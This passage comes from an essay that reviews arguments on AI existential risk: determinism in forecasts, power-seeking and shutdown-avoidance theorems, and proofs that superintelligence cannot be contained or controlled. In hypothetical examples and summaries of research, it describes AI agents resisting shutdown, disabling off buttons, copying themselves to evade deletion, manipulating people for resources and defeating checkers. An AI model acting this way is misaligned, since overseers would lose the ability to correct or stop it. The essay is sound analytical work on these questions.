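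Bostrom rejects the equal-danger claim in the same paper. He writes that the results of obtaining all these capabilities may depend on the order in which people develop technologies, on laws and culture, on the choices of individuals and institutions, and on chance. Having a capability does not mean that people will use it in a particular way, or at all. He also says that someone can think technology plays a large role in history without accepting "any strong form of technological determinism", and that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen elsewhere or never. Since 2002 he has recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which would make no sense if the order didn't matter. For someone who thinks advanced AI will come eventually, how developers build it matters more, because never having it is not an option.

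### What journal articles leave out

A broad literature review can help show whether other writers on AI risk are determinists. On 27 September 2024, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work connecting AI with existential or catastrophic risk, human extinction or uncontrollable AI. They found 233 items, removed 45 duplicates, and kept 110 of the remaining 188 after reading the abstracts. They excluded another 29 during close reading, which left 81. At least two of the three researchers read each of these papers and recorded its definition of AI, its estimates of dates and probabilities, and the background conditions it discussed.

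Background conditions are the things AI development needs, such as investment, a favorable political climate, chips, training data and data centers. Bareis and colleagues report that "almost no contribution" does justice to them. In the papers they reviewed, AI's capabilities instead grow steadily as a matter of course, which they take as a sign of a determinist view of the world. Most of the papers' authors were computer scientists and engineers, and Bareis and colleagues suspect that the shortage of work from the social sciences explains this neglect of background conditions.

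They name a few exceptions. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that resource shortages and the laws of physics will limit progress in AI, partly because transistors are getting harder to shrink. Leggett compares out-of-control AI with the corporate market economy, which he describes as a machine that already manipulates people solely for a return on capital. Singler analyzes stories about an AI apocalypse and how they change the way people think about themselves.

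Thorstad is an odd exception if the complaint is that nobody seems to control technology. Physical limits on transistors, like growth curves, are not human decisions. If those limits stopped progress, technology would still have followed its own course. Bareis and colleagues mainly want to know whether the predicted futures are plausible, and hardware limits are relevant to that. Leggett's paper comes closer to the separate question of whether people can change the outcome, since people design corporations and can change the law that governs them.

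The review's finding is also a judgment about the 81 papers as a whole, and other parts of the review complicate it. In one of the papers, Turchin ties the probability of a breakthrough to the number of researchers, and so to the money and attention that AI receives. Yampolskiy is pessimistic because most advanced AI projects have no built-in safety mechanisms, which is a fact about how developers work. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that one kind of system, the language agent, could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. All of these writers believe that the way people develop AI affects the danger, though they say little about ownership, chip supply or politics.

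Whether that silence is a fault depends on the paper's subject. A toxicologist can explain how a poison kills without discussing who sells it, and a philosopher can ask whether a machine with a certain goal would resist shutdown without mentioning data centers. But the date when such a machine will exist depends on how much companies spend and whether they can get the chips, so anyone predicting that date should discuss both rather than take them for granted. Several papers in the review repeat a survey result in which experts, on average, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. The respondents must have assumed something about funding and regulation, and a paper that repeats only the year leaves those assumptions out.

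The sample is also limited to indexed publications, which Bareis and colleagues chose because they expected those to meet high standards of argument. They acknowledge that this leaves out some views in the field. It also leaves out most of the arguments that made the subject famous. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice* are books, and MIRI publishes much of its case on its own website. Bareis and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that publications without peer review dominate the debate, and they remark that critical scholars seem to publish elsewhere. The 81 papers therefore show a real gap in one part of the literature, but they can't show that Ord or MIRI ignores politics.

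Bareis and colleagues use "autonomous" to describe both an AI system that might seize control of infrastructure and AI development as a whole, but these are different kinds of autonomy. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its servers, and the agent copies itself elsewhere and evades every attempt to delete it. The agent would be highly autonomous, but it would still exist because of the company's decisions. Someone can therefore fear that an AI system will become unstoppable without believing that AI development is outside human control.

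The two ideas overlap in an intelligence explosion, where AI systems take over designing better AI systems. From then on, technology really would develop without people directing it. But people would have to start the process and supply the computers, and whether to do so is one of the most important choices in AI development.

### "Catastrophe unless we act"

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, studied three manifesto-like documents, a kind of text that a search of journals misses. Each document represented a different camp. MIRI's *The Problem* represented people who worry about extinction, and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, represented those who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represented critics of the harm that AI already does,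 such as surveillance and discrimination. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked the same questions about each document, including whether it presents AI's development as inevitable or as something people can shape.

Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in the accounts of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. They call MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic" because it shows AI on a path to catastrophe unless governments intervene drastically and soon. Andreessen explicitly rejects technological determinism, yet he holds that prosperity can come only through free markets and more technology. DAIR's members also reject determinism, but Oldenburg and Papyshev read them as saying that AI will inevitably entrench existing inequality unless communities organize against it. They conclude that all three camps believe the future is fixed unless someone carries out that camp's own remedy.

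A warning that disaster will happen unless people act is not fatalistic. A fatalist believes that the outcome will be the same whatever people do. In one ancient argument of this type, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. A doctor who tells a patient "you will die without this operation" believes that the operation would help. MIRI's estimate of a more than 90% chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response is like the doctor's warning. Warnings from the AI critics at DAIR have the same form, so the charge is unfair to them too.

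Someone with a very low opinion of governments can be mistaken for a fatalist. She may think that a worldwide treaty would remove most of the risk but give the treaty only a 2% chance of being adopted. Her estimate of the total risk will then be almost as high as a fatalist's, although her pessimism is a version of the no-uptake claim.

Some of Oldenburg and Papyshev's objections survive this distinction. They complain that MIRI offers a single remedy, a worldwide "off switch", and leaves humanity with two possible futures. This framing has little to do with determinism, but it depends on MIRI's belief that every way of building superintelligence with today's knowledge is about equally deadly. Someone who thinks that better monitoring or slower development would remove a third of the risk will see more than two futures. Oldenburg and Papyshev are also right that MIRI and DAIR disagree about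 who should decide. MIRI hopes for coordination between governments, while DAIR wants the people a technology affects to help design it and to be free to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev credit only DAIR with putting refusal at the center of its thinking, but a worldwide halt is also a refusal, on a much larger scale.

AI development continues only because thousands of people act every day. Investors put up money, companies order chips, officials approve power lines for data centers, and researchers accept jobs. The phrase "unless we act" is misleading because it suggests that development would continue even if everyone did nothing. "Unless these people stop" would be more accurate, and it would remind readers that some of them could stop.

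Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge some of their study's limits, calling it a snapshot and saying that three texts do not cover every position. A single MIRI essay can't represent the views of Hendrycks and colleagues, who trace much of the danger to competition and weak organizations, or of Ord, who lowered his estimates because he expects people to respond. Oldenburg and Papyshev also set out to investigate how the three groups make AI's future look inevitable, so they were unlikely to find a group that doesn't. They use the term "determinism" broadly as well. They see "a subtle determinism" in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into risk categories before anyone is harmed, because lawmakers assume they can identify the risks in advance. Fire codes rest on the same assumption, so they would also count as deterministic by this standard.

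In place of determinism they recommend what they call pragmatic governance, in which officials collect evidence of harm from existing systems, try out rules on a small scale and revise them. They acknowledge that nobody can revise the rules after an extinction. In response they point to nuclear power, where the American regulator updated its requirements after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima and also modeled rare disasters in advance. Most AI failures so far have been small and visible, they suggest, so people could improve oversight before the dangerous systems arrive. They leave open whether the comparison with nuclear power holds. Kraus and Yudkowsky disagree over much the same question, whether lessons from weaker AI systems will apply to stronger ones.

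### Can someone who wants a halt think AI is inevitable?

Calls to halt AI development do not treat technology as autonomous in the strict sense, because there is no point in asking people to decide against advanced AI if it will come whatever they decide. Yet critics sometimes list these calls as examples of determinism. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) is a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. It describes a pessimistic kind of determinism and gives as an example Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, whose headline ended "We Need to Shut it All Down". Whatever is wrong with Yudkowsky's argument, he was asking governments to prevent something he thought they could prevent.

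Bareis and colleagues also supply evidence against the charge when they describe how fear of extinction has influenced politics. They mention the 2023 pause letter and California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required safety tests, created an oversight board and made companies liable for harm. The governor vetoed the bill. The people who wrote and supported these proposals evidently believed that laws and agreements could change what companies build.

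Two weaker beliefs about arrival are compatible with wanting a halt, and Dafoe's mechanism leads to one of them. A person may think that competition makes advanced AI practically certain for as long as the competition lasts. She would then expect a pause by one company or a ban by one country to achieve little, because rivals would carry on. A treaty that binds all the rivals is different, because it acts on the competition itself. This would explain why MIRI wants a worldwide halt and takes so little comfort from smaller measures. The dispute between MIRI and its critics should therefore be about whether governments could agree on such a treaty and enforce it.

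Bostrom's conjecture leads to the other belief, that a halt can only postpone advanced AI. Someone who holds it can still support a pause of ten or fifty years if she thinks researchers would use the time to learn how to make AI safe. She would have no reason to support a permanent ban unless she also wanted to end technological development in general or saw AI as an exception to the conjecture.

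### Forecasts that leave out the decisions

The charge fits some forecasts much better than it fits calls for a halt. Loi and colleagues think the mistake happens when writers start with some probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist one day, then drop the probability and treat AGI as a fixed point around which people make policy. Whether to build AGI at all should be one of the policy questions, but it never comes up. They write that the debate turns to aligning superintelligence "given that it is coming", and people stop asking what kinds of AI they want, who should develop them and under what constraints.

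They quote two examples. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the effective intellectual labor AI models provide is growing more than twentyfold each year. They argued that the trends behind this growth would have to "effectively grind to a halt" for business to go on as usual.

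MacAskill and Moorhouse base this on measured trends, so it is too strong to say they assume it without evidence. The problem is what they treat as needing an explanation. The trends they list are more efficient training, improvements after training, larger training runs and more computing power for running the finished models. The last two grow because companies buy more chips every year. A government could tax those purchases or cap the size of training runs, and investors could stop funding both. Someone who expects none of this to happen may use the trends as a best guess, but she is then predicting what governments and investors will do as well as how technology will progress. Readers need to know that she is making both predictions because they may agree with only one.

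Among the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed, one by the philosopher Leonard Dung reaches an unusually blunt and unconditional conclusion that AI will lead to the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2100 at the latest. But Dung takes society into account. He argues that if people can build AI systems powerful enough to disempower humanity, they will, because the incentives are strong and coordination is hard. Dafoe's mechanism would predict that such systems will be built for the same reason. Better coordination would undermine this reasoning, so the critics' most natural reply to Dung is to dispute how hard coordination is.

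Critics outside universities often criticize the companies. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Eisikovits (2024) lists several forms of the claim that AI is inevitable. Salespeople tell firms that they will fall behind without AI, promoters tell teachers that students must learn to use it, and military planners warn that China and Russia are already building AI weapons. Eisikovits finds the military argument the most serious but notes that it favors an arms race over arms control. He also advises readers to notice who says that AI is inevitable, because companies earn money when people believe it.

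His main counterexample is the smartphone. For about fifteen years phones and social media seemed unavoidable, but after evidence emerged that they harmed teenagers' mental health, school districts across the United States began to ban phones. This is good evidence that people don't have to use whatever technology exists. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because the bans worked one school at a time while manufacturers kept making phones and everyone else kept using them. Similar partial restrictions would help a great deal if the danger comes from widespread careless use, but if it comes from a single uncontrollable system, a ban would have to reach every laboratory able to build one.

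In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) extends the suspicion to people who warn about extinction. He was responding to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the alarm that followed. Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, partly through a story that presents technical progress as "tantamount to an inevitable law of nature". That description fits some of the industry's marketing, but it doesn't fit Coxon, who assumed that companies could choose differently when he accused two of them of gambling with people's lives and asked them to coordinate.

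Still, Coxon's account of his former colleagues, who felt they had to reach superintelligence before less responsible rivals did, gives Ball some support. Such a belief can be self-fulfilling. If each of five companies expects the other four to go ahead, each has a reason to do the same, and all five do. The technology would then look unstoppable, although any of the five might have preferred an agreement to stop. Repeating that AI is inevitable does damage in this situation because it strengthens the expectations that keep the companies going.

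Those who argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk have a strong reply to the general charge, because their arguments never depended on inevitability. People buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down. The accusation that a possibility has turned into a certainty is wrong in cases like Carlsmith's. His first two premises are that people will be able to build powerful planning systems by 2070 and that they will have strong reasons to. He gave these a combined probability of 52%, so he thought it almost as likely as not that at least one would fail. Someone who believed the technology was unstoppable would have given a number near 100%.

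Loi and colleagues could grant all of this and still make a narrower objection. Carlsmith's 52% estimate depends partly on incentives, which new laws could change. Anyone who treats it as fixed and asks only how to prepare has again left out the decision about whether to build, even though 52% is far from certainty. Forecasters can fix this fairly simply by giving two probabilities that advanced AI arrives by a certain year, one if governments leave spending on chips and training runs alone and another if they limit it.

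## Whether dangerous goals follow from capability itself

Governments can limit spending on chips and training runs. Those limits may determine whether anyone builds advanced AI, but they don't settle how dangerous it would be. The best-known argument that advanced AI would be equally dangerous however it is built combines two of Bostrom's ideas, one about the goals a very capable system could have and the other about what it would do to reach them.

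### Any goal with any level of intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A system could therefore plan better than any person even if its only final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible.

Some critics find such a system absurd. Vold and Harris report that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger expects a superintelligence to be better than people at moral reasoning and therefore benevolent. But understanding morality is different from caring about it. A swindler may know exactly how much his victims will suffer and cheat them anyway. Vold and Harris also find support for the thesis in David Hume, who argued that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is. If so, a system might learn any number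 of such facts without ever reaching a moral conclusion.

If the thesis is true, a highly intelligent system could have harmless goals as easily as harmful ones, so its intelligence would be no reason to expect it to be either good or bad. Something else has to determine its goals, and Vold and Harris note that people have the advantage of building the system and choosing its initial goals. They think choosing well will be hard, because people disagree about values, leave things out when they state them, as King Midas did, and often fail to live up to them.

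Yudkowsky describes a map of all possible minds, with every human mind inside one tiny circle. This is alarming only if developers pick a point on the map more or less blindly. If training steers them toward one part of the map, the size of the rest matters much less.

### Why different goals might lead to the same behavior

Bostrom's other idea, instrumental convergence, is that some things help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's current goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A system that calculates digits of pi can calculate more of them if nobody switches it off, and more still if it has every computer on Earth. Omohundro similarly argued that more resources help with almost any goal, because all computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and energy.

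A system doesn't need ill will toward people to harm them. Vold and Harris quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone in charge of a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill, even though that person doesn't hate ants.

If instrumental convergence holds, training would have almost no effect on the risk. A system whose goal was to make paperclips and one whose goal was to compute digits of pi would both resist shutdown, so changing the goal would not remove the danger.

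In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow distinguishes the claim that power and resources would be useful to an AI system if it had them from the claim that the system will probably pursue them. Bostrom treats these as one claim, but a prediction of catastrophe requires the second. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources or make itself smarter first, since that would delay the milk.

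### A choice among ten end states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form.

An agent chooses once among ten end states, one of which is shutdown. It values each state at an independent random number between 0 and 1 and picks the state with the highest value. Each state is equally likely to have the highest value, so the agent has a 90% chance of avoiding shutdown. The agent usually avoids shutdown because there are nine alternatives, without anyone having given it a fear of shutdown.

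Turner and colleagues prove a more general result for environments where an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each. They take any assignment of rewards to states and count the ways to shuffle those rewards. Ten different rewards can be arranged among ten states in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 9! = 362,880 of them, again one in ten.

In larger environments, one action may lead to a region that offers everything another region offers and more. Turner and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, at least as many arrangements of reward favor the larger region as the smaller one. Shutdown is a single state the agent can never leave, so an agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run tends to avoid it. In Pac-Man, most possible reward functions favor not dying straight away, even though most of them are nothing like the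 game's usual score.

They measure an agent's power in a state s by how well it could do from there, on average, across many possible goals:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

The reward function R gives a reward R(s) for state s. V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can earn from s onward under R. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction (1 − γ)/γ keeps the total from growing without limit. If rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

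Turning these counts into a forecast about real AI requires assuming that goals are drawn at random, with every arrangement of rewards equally likely. A different assumption gives a different forecast. For example, if developers made shutdown more attractive, its value might be drawn at random between 0 and 2, while the other nine options' values were still drawn between 0 and 1. Half the time, shutdown's value would be above 1 and therefore higher than all the others. The other half, it would have a one in ten chance of being the highest. Shutdown would then be best in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%, of draws.

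Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they write that finding one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard. In his thesis, Turner (2022) drew the stronger conclusion that, since most goals conflict with people's, an agent "would very probably resist correction". But even if most possible goals conflict with people's, a trained agent may not be likely to have one of them, because its goals depend on how it was trained.

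Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this step. He would much rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. If someone shuffled his values, he might prefer to rob her, and if blackmail and murder were also available, the great majority of shuffles would favor a crime. That doesn't make him lucky to be law-abiding, because his upbringing didn't shuffle his values. The number of bad options is little evidence of how likely he was to come to want one.

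Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one describes shutdown. In a simplified version of his example, developers replace the single shutdown state with 90 different dreams from which the agent never returns, such as dreams of counting sheep. With nine other end states available, an agent with random values has a 90 in 99 chance, or about 91%, of choosing a dream. If AI systems chose this way, developers could make them harmless by telling them about the dreams. A defender of the theorems might answer that a sensible agent would see that the dreams are much alike, but then their values are not independent draws, and counting states no longer reliably predicts what the agent will do.

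### What random goals would imply

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, Sia, has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks which kinds of choices she is more likely to make than chance alone would suggest. He finds that she leans toward choices that leave less to luck, that preserve her current desires, and that give her more choices later. He finds no such bias toward survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources as such.

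In a simple example, Sia is less likely to prefer an option that leaves the outcome to chance. Suppose she can have outcome A for certain, have outcome B for certain, or flip a coin between C and D, and her desire for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The value of the coin flip is the average of her desires for C and D, so it is rarely very high. The flip is the best option 7 times in 24, or about 29% of the time, while A and B are each best about 35% of the time.

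Gallow and Turner agree that agents lean toward keeping options open. They seem to disagree about survival partly because they model the world differently. In Turner and colleagues' examples, shutdown is a single state. Gallow gives Sia, his hypothetical agent, desires about entire ways the world could turn out, and it could turn out in many ways after she is shut down.

One possible reply to Gallow is that many plans can share a first step. Suppose nine of the ten end states in the earlier example require the agent to buy more computers first. Each end state is still best in only one draw out of ten, but buying computers is the right first step in nine. This would be real convergence, although how many goals share a step depends on the situation. Buying computers doesn't help deliver milk, for example. Answering critics online, Gallow wrote that early actions that open up more choices also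 tend to leave more to chance, and that he has "no idea" which tendency will be stronger in a particular decision. He thought it was most natural to object to how he spread probability over Sia's desires, but he wanted objectors to say which probabilities to use instead. For a real system, the right probabilities depend on how its developers trained it.

Even Sia's tendency to protect her desires is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader replied that AI systems will plausibly want to preserve themselves anyway, since people roughly do and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. This may well be right, but it is a prediction about what developers will build rather than a claim about every rational agent.

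### How much power an AI system would want

An agent that avoids shutdown may still have no interest in ruling the world. Thorstad says that he wants money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some power, but very few want permanent control over humanity. A prediction of catastrophe therefore needs the much stronger premise that many capable agents would seek so much power that people would permanently lose theirs.

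Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. Cappelen and colleagues think that convergence may stop well short of destroying humanity. They point out that a state can seek power without wiping out rival states, since it may care at least a little about their people.

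A model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares comes closer to describing a catastrophe. In it, an agent divides its resources among regions of the universe and strips any region it cares little about if it can use the resources better elsewhere, which would be terrible for people living there. Thorstad (2024), who examines the model in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, notes that the agent's concern for each region comes from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers. If they gave the human region the most weight, the same mathematics would have the agent bring resources to people. MIRI would reply that nobody yet knows how to give a trained system a particular concern, but that is a claim about present methods.

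In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, but doubt that it would have reason to harm people. They argue that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would presumably try to preserve humanity. They compare this with people's dependence on plants for oxygen. A superintelligence might decide that people were superfluous only if machines ran the whole economy, including mines, shipping and chip factories. They expect that reaching such an economy would take a long time, with many points at which people could step in.

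Their argument is itself a case of instrumental convergence, because it gives an AI system with almost any goal a reason to keep people alive. That reason weakens as companies automate the work people do for AI. It also protects people's lives better than their freedom, just as a farmer who depends on his cows keeps them alive but doesn't let them run the farm.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could count on intervening once a superintelligence exists. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion might earn money on financial markets and talk people into giving it what it needs. This reply is about what a hostile superintelligence could do, and leaves open why it would be hostile. Both sides agree that people can make effective choices before they build such a system.

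### Goals that training leaves unsettled

Real AI systems get any goals they have from training. After a conference accepted *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues updated the paper to point out that the best possible way of acting can be very different from the way a real system learns to act. They had also assumed that a reward function describes what a trained agent wants. This is roughly true of a chess program rewarded only for winning, but false in other cases. Turner has argued that reward is not what trained systems optimize, according to *The Veto Variable* (2026).

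A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting may come to like sitting, biscuits, or pleasing its owner. All three motives produce the same behavior during training, and could lead to different behavior only when the situation changes, such as when someone else offers the biscuit. AI developers similarly reward behavior and have to guess at the goal behind it.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the earlier result to agents that choose imperfectly, including ones that learn from experience. They found that many ways of making decisions are "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing the objective leads the agent to different outcomes, and that agents that decide in these ways tend to seek power. If a training process can steer an agent to any of ten end states with equal ease, and one of them is shutdown, then nine of the ten possible targets avoid shutdown. But the developers choose the target,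 and they can choose shutdown because the target is easy to change. According to *The Veto Variable*, the result concerns tendencies across possible goals and establishes nothing about a particular agent.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar went further in 2023 by taking an agent's training into account. They considered every goal consistent with that training and argued that an agent with one of these goals "is likely to take actions that avoid shutdown in a new situation". This answers the part of Thorstad's complaint about ignoring the effects of training.

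In the ten-state example, suppose a person has asked the agent to stop, and developers have trained it until shutdown has the highest value among five of the states. After release, the agent discovers that it can reach the other five. If their values are random draws from the same range, the highest of all ten is equally likely to be in either half, so shutdown has a 50% chance of still having the highest value. Training has raised the chance from 10% to 50%, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the states it didn't cover. If it had covered nine states, the chance would be 90%.

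In this example, the agent learns nothing in training about states it hasn't seen. Real systems do generalize, sometimes badly, like the agent that went to the coin's old location. Thorstad doesn't expect this to happen on a catastrophic scale, because most of the known examples come from simple agents in narrow environments. He argues that a system that has learned from text about nearly every area of human life is much less likely to make such a mistake.

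As an illustration, he asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up its research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model knows what people consider wrong, but weak evidence that a more capable system would act on that knowledge when it could gain by ignoring it. Experiments that give trained models tasks and chances to misbehave are a better test.

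### Whether training can keep up

Skill at planning does not guarantee that an agent has good values. Any capable agent with a goal it can always advance further, and no other values to restrain it, has reason to avoid shutdown if it can. Developers therefore can't assume that a system will let people correct it just because nobody taught it to resist.

The equal-danger claim would be true if every training method left an agent's goals about as dangerous as random ones, but none of these arguments shows that.

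Capability still makes the trainer's job harder. Turner and colleagues expect incentives to seek power to be stronger in more complex environments, and a more capable agent can reach more states. In the ten-state example, suppose the agent gained access to 45 new states instead of five. Training that covered the same five states would leave shutdown only a 10% chance of being best, the same chance it had among ten states with no training. A method that works on today's systems could therefore fail on much stronger ones, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn, unless developers broaden training as capability grows or the agent applies what it learned to situations nobody anticipated.

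## Whether advanced AI can be controlled at all

If training leaves a capable system with goals that nobody intended, people will need to control it. Several researchers argue that they couldn't, and some offer mathematical proofs. If those proofs covered every possible system, careful development would do little to lower the risk, whatever goals the system had.

### Stopping, predicting and proving

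"Control" can mean the ability to stop a system while it is running, to predict what it will do, or to prove before switching it on that it will never do certain things.

Predicting what a system will do, proving limits on its behavior, and controlling it are separate abilities. Astronomers can predict an eclipse but can't stop it. A programmer can prove that a chess program will never make an illegal move without being able to predict its next move. OpenAI did not foresee that its agents would break into Hugging Face, but it could still restrict them afterward.

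In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collects impossibility results and warnings from thirteen fields, including economics and astronomy, and concludes that no controllable design for superintelligence exists. He deliberately considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

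Like Bostrom, Yampolskiy thinks an advanced AI may resist shutdown, for example by disabling its off button. He also thinks any mechanism able to restrain a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent, so people would need a controlled superintelligence before they could build one. These are reasons for worry, but they aren't proofs. People can cut the power to a machine smarter than they are if they notice the danger in time and the machine hasn't copied itself elsewhere. Yampolskiy also quotes researchers who found it unclear whether *all* learning algorithms can easily be made safe to interrupt. If some can, developers' choice of algorithm matters.

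Yampolskiy offers a proof that no person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions herself, so she would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But people can often predict results without predicting the steps. A beginner can't guess a grandmaster's moves, yet she can be confident that she will lose and that the grandmaster will follow the rules. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance.

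He points out that an advance proof of safety can contain mistakes, that physicists may revise the laws it relies on, and that engineers would have to repeat the work for every new version of a system. He cites the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about a piece of code, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

A few of his arguments don't concern any of these abilities. He imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!", which it can't obey without disobeying. This shows that no system can follow every possible order, but a human assistant couldn't follow that one either. He also cites theorems about the difficulty of combining many people's preferences into one. These imply that it is hard to decide what an AI should do, but people who disagree about that might still be able to switch it off.

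Yampolskiy sets a very high standard for control because he thinks that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where existential harm is possible. By contrast, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats control as the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt AI. That capacity can be stronger or weaker, and the paper does not assume that future systems will be uncontrollable. If development choices could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 1%, the risk would depend heavily on how AI is developed, even though a system with a 1% chance would not be completely safe.

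### Why no procedure can recognize every harmful program

The best-known proof is about establishing safety in advance. It appears in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) and builds on a result that Turing proved in 1936.

Some programs eventually finish, or "halt", and others run forever. Turing proved that no procedure can correctly predict which will happen for every program and every input. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that uses it to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. The program would run forever if the procedure predicted that it would halt, and halt if the procedure predicted that it would run forever, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

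Alfonseca and colleagues use this result as follows:

1. Suppose there is a procedure that can examine any program, with any input, and always tell correctly whether running it will harm people.
2. Take any computation at all, and call it T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where T can't hurt anyone, and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T halts and is harmless if T runs forever.
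4. Asking the procedure whether the new program is harmful would therefore reveal whether T halts, and this would work for every T.
5. Turing proved that no procedure can do that, so the supposed procedure can't exist.

Under one strict definition, containment means stopping a program whenever it would harm people and allowing it otherwise. This is impossible because it requires a procedure that can always determine whether a program would harm people, and no such procedure can exist.

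Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved it, although checks up to 4 × 10¹⁸ have found no exception. So even though the program is short and easy to read, nobody can currently certify that the safe will stay shut.

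He also shows that a gatekeeper who watches programs run will eventually catch every one that opens the safe, but can't clear every program that never will. A program that has behaved well so far might still open the safe at its next step.

### The programs that developers choose

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues applies to a procedure that must judge any program it is given. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. Their paper mentions about 40 very small programs that seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, proved whether each program of that size eventually stops, even though no method can do this for programs of all sizes.

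A gatekeeper can also refuse any program that it can't clear, but it will then reject some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle shows when a checkable list can include every program that the gatekeeper must allow and none that it must refuse.

In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, cases that were impossible to check were rare. The trouble came from programs written to defeat the checker. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about a superintelligence that might have a reason to defeat its checkers.

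Limiting how long programs may run makes the question answerable, since someone can run each program for the full time in a sealed test environment and see what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this for every program. If one were, a program could run the checker on itself and use the remaining time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

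Alfonseca and colleagues apply their proof to superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program and can take at least one action that harms people. An ordinary laptop meets the first condition, apart from its limited memory. The second depends partly on what developers connect the system to. In the proof, the program T is harmless because it is cut off from the world. A superintelligence that talks to people would be much harder to isolate.

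Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricted programs can't solve problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but their claim is a judgment about what people will want from AI, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

Yampolskiy concedes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that we would be "toast" if we had to control a superintelligence that arrived from outer space, but that we get to design ours. Yampolskiy agrees in theory but doubts that this will help in practice. About 10,000 people might attend a leading AI conference while 100 attend its safety workshop, so he puts the chance that safety-minded researchers build the first human-level AI at about 1%. If they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, the chance rises to about 9%, leaving a 91% chance that people will have to deal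 with an arbitrary AI.

This is a rough version of the no-uptake claim, because workshop attendance is a poor measure of how companies build their systems. A developer who never attends may still test a system and restrict what it can do.

### Systems built so that people can check them

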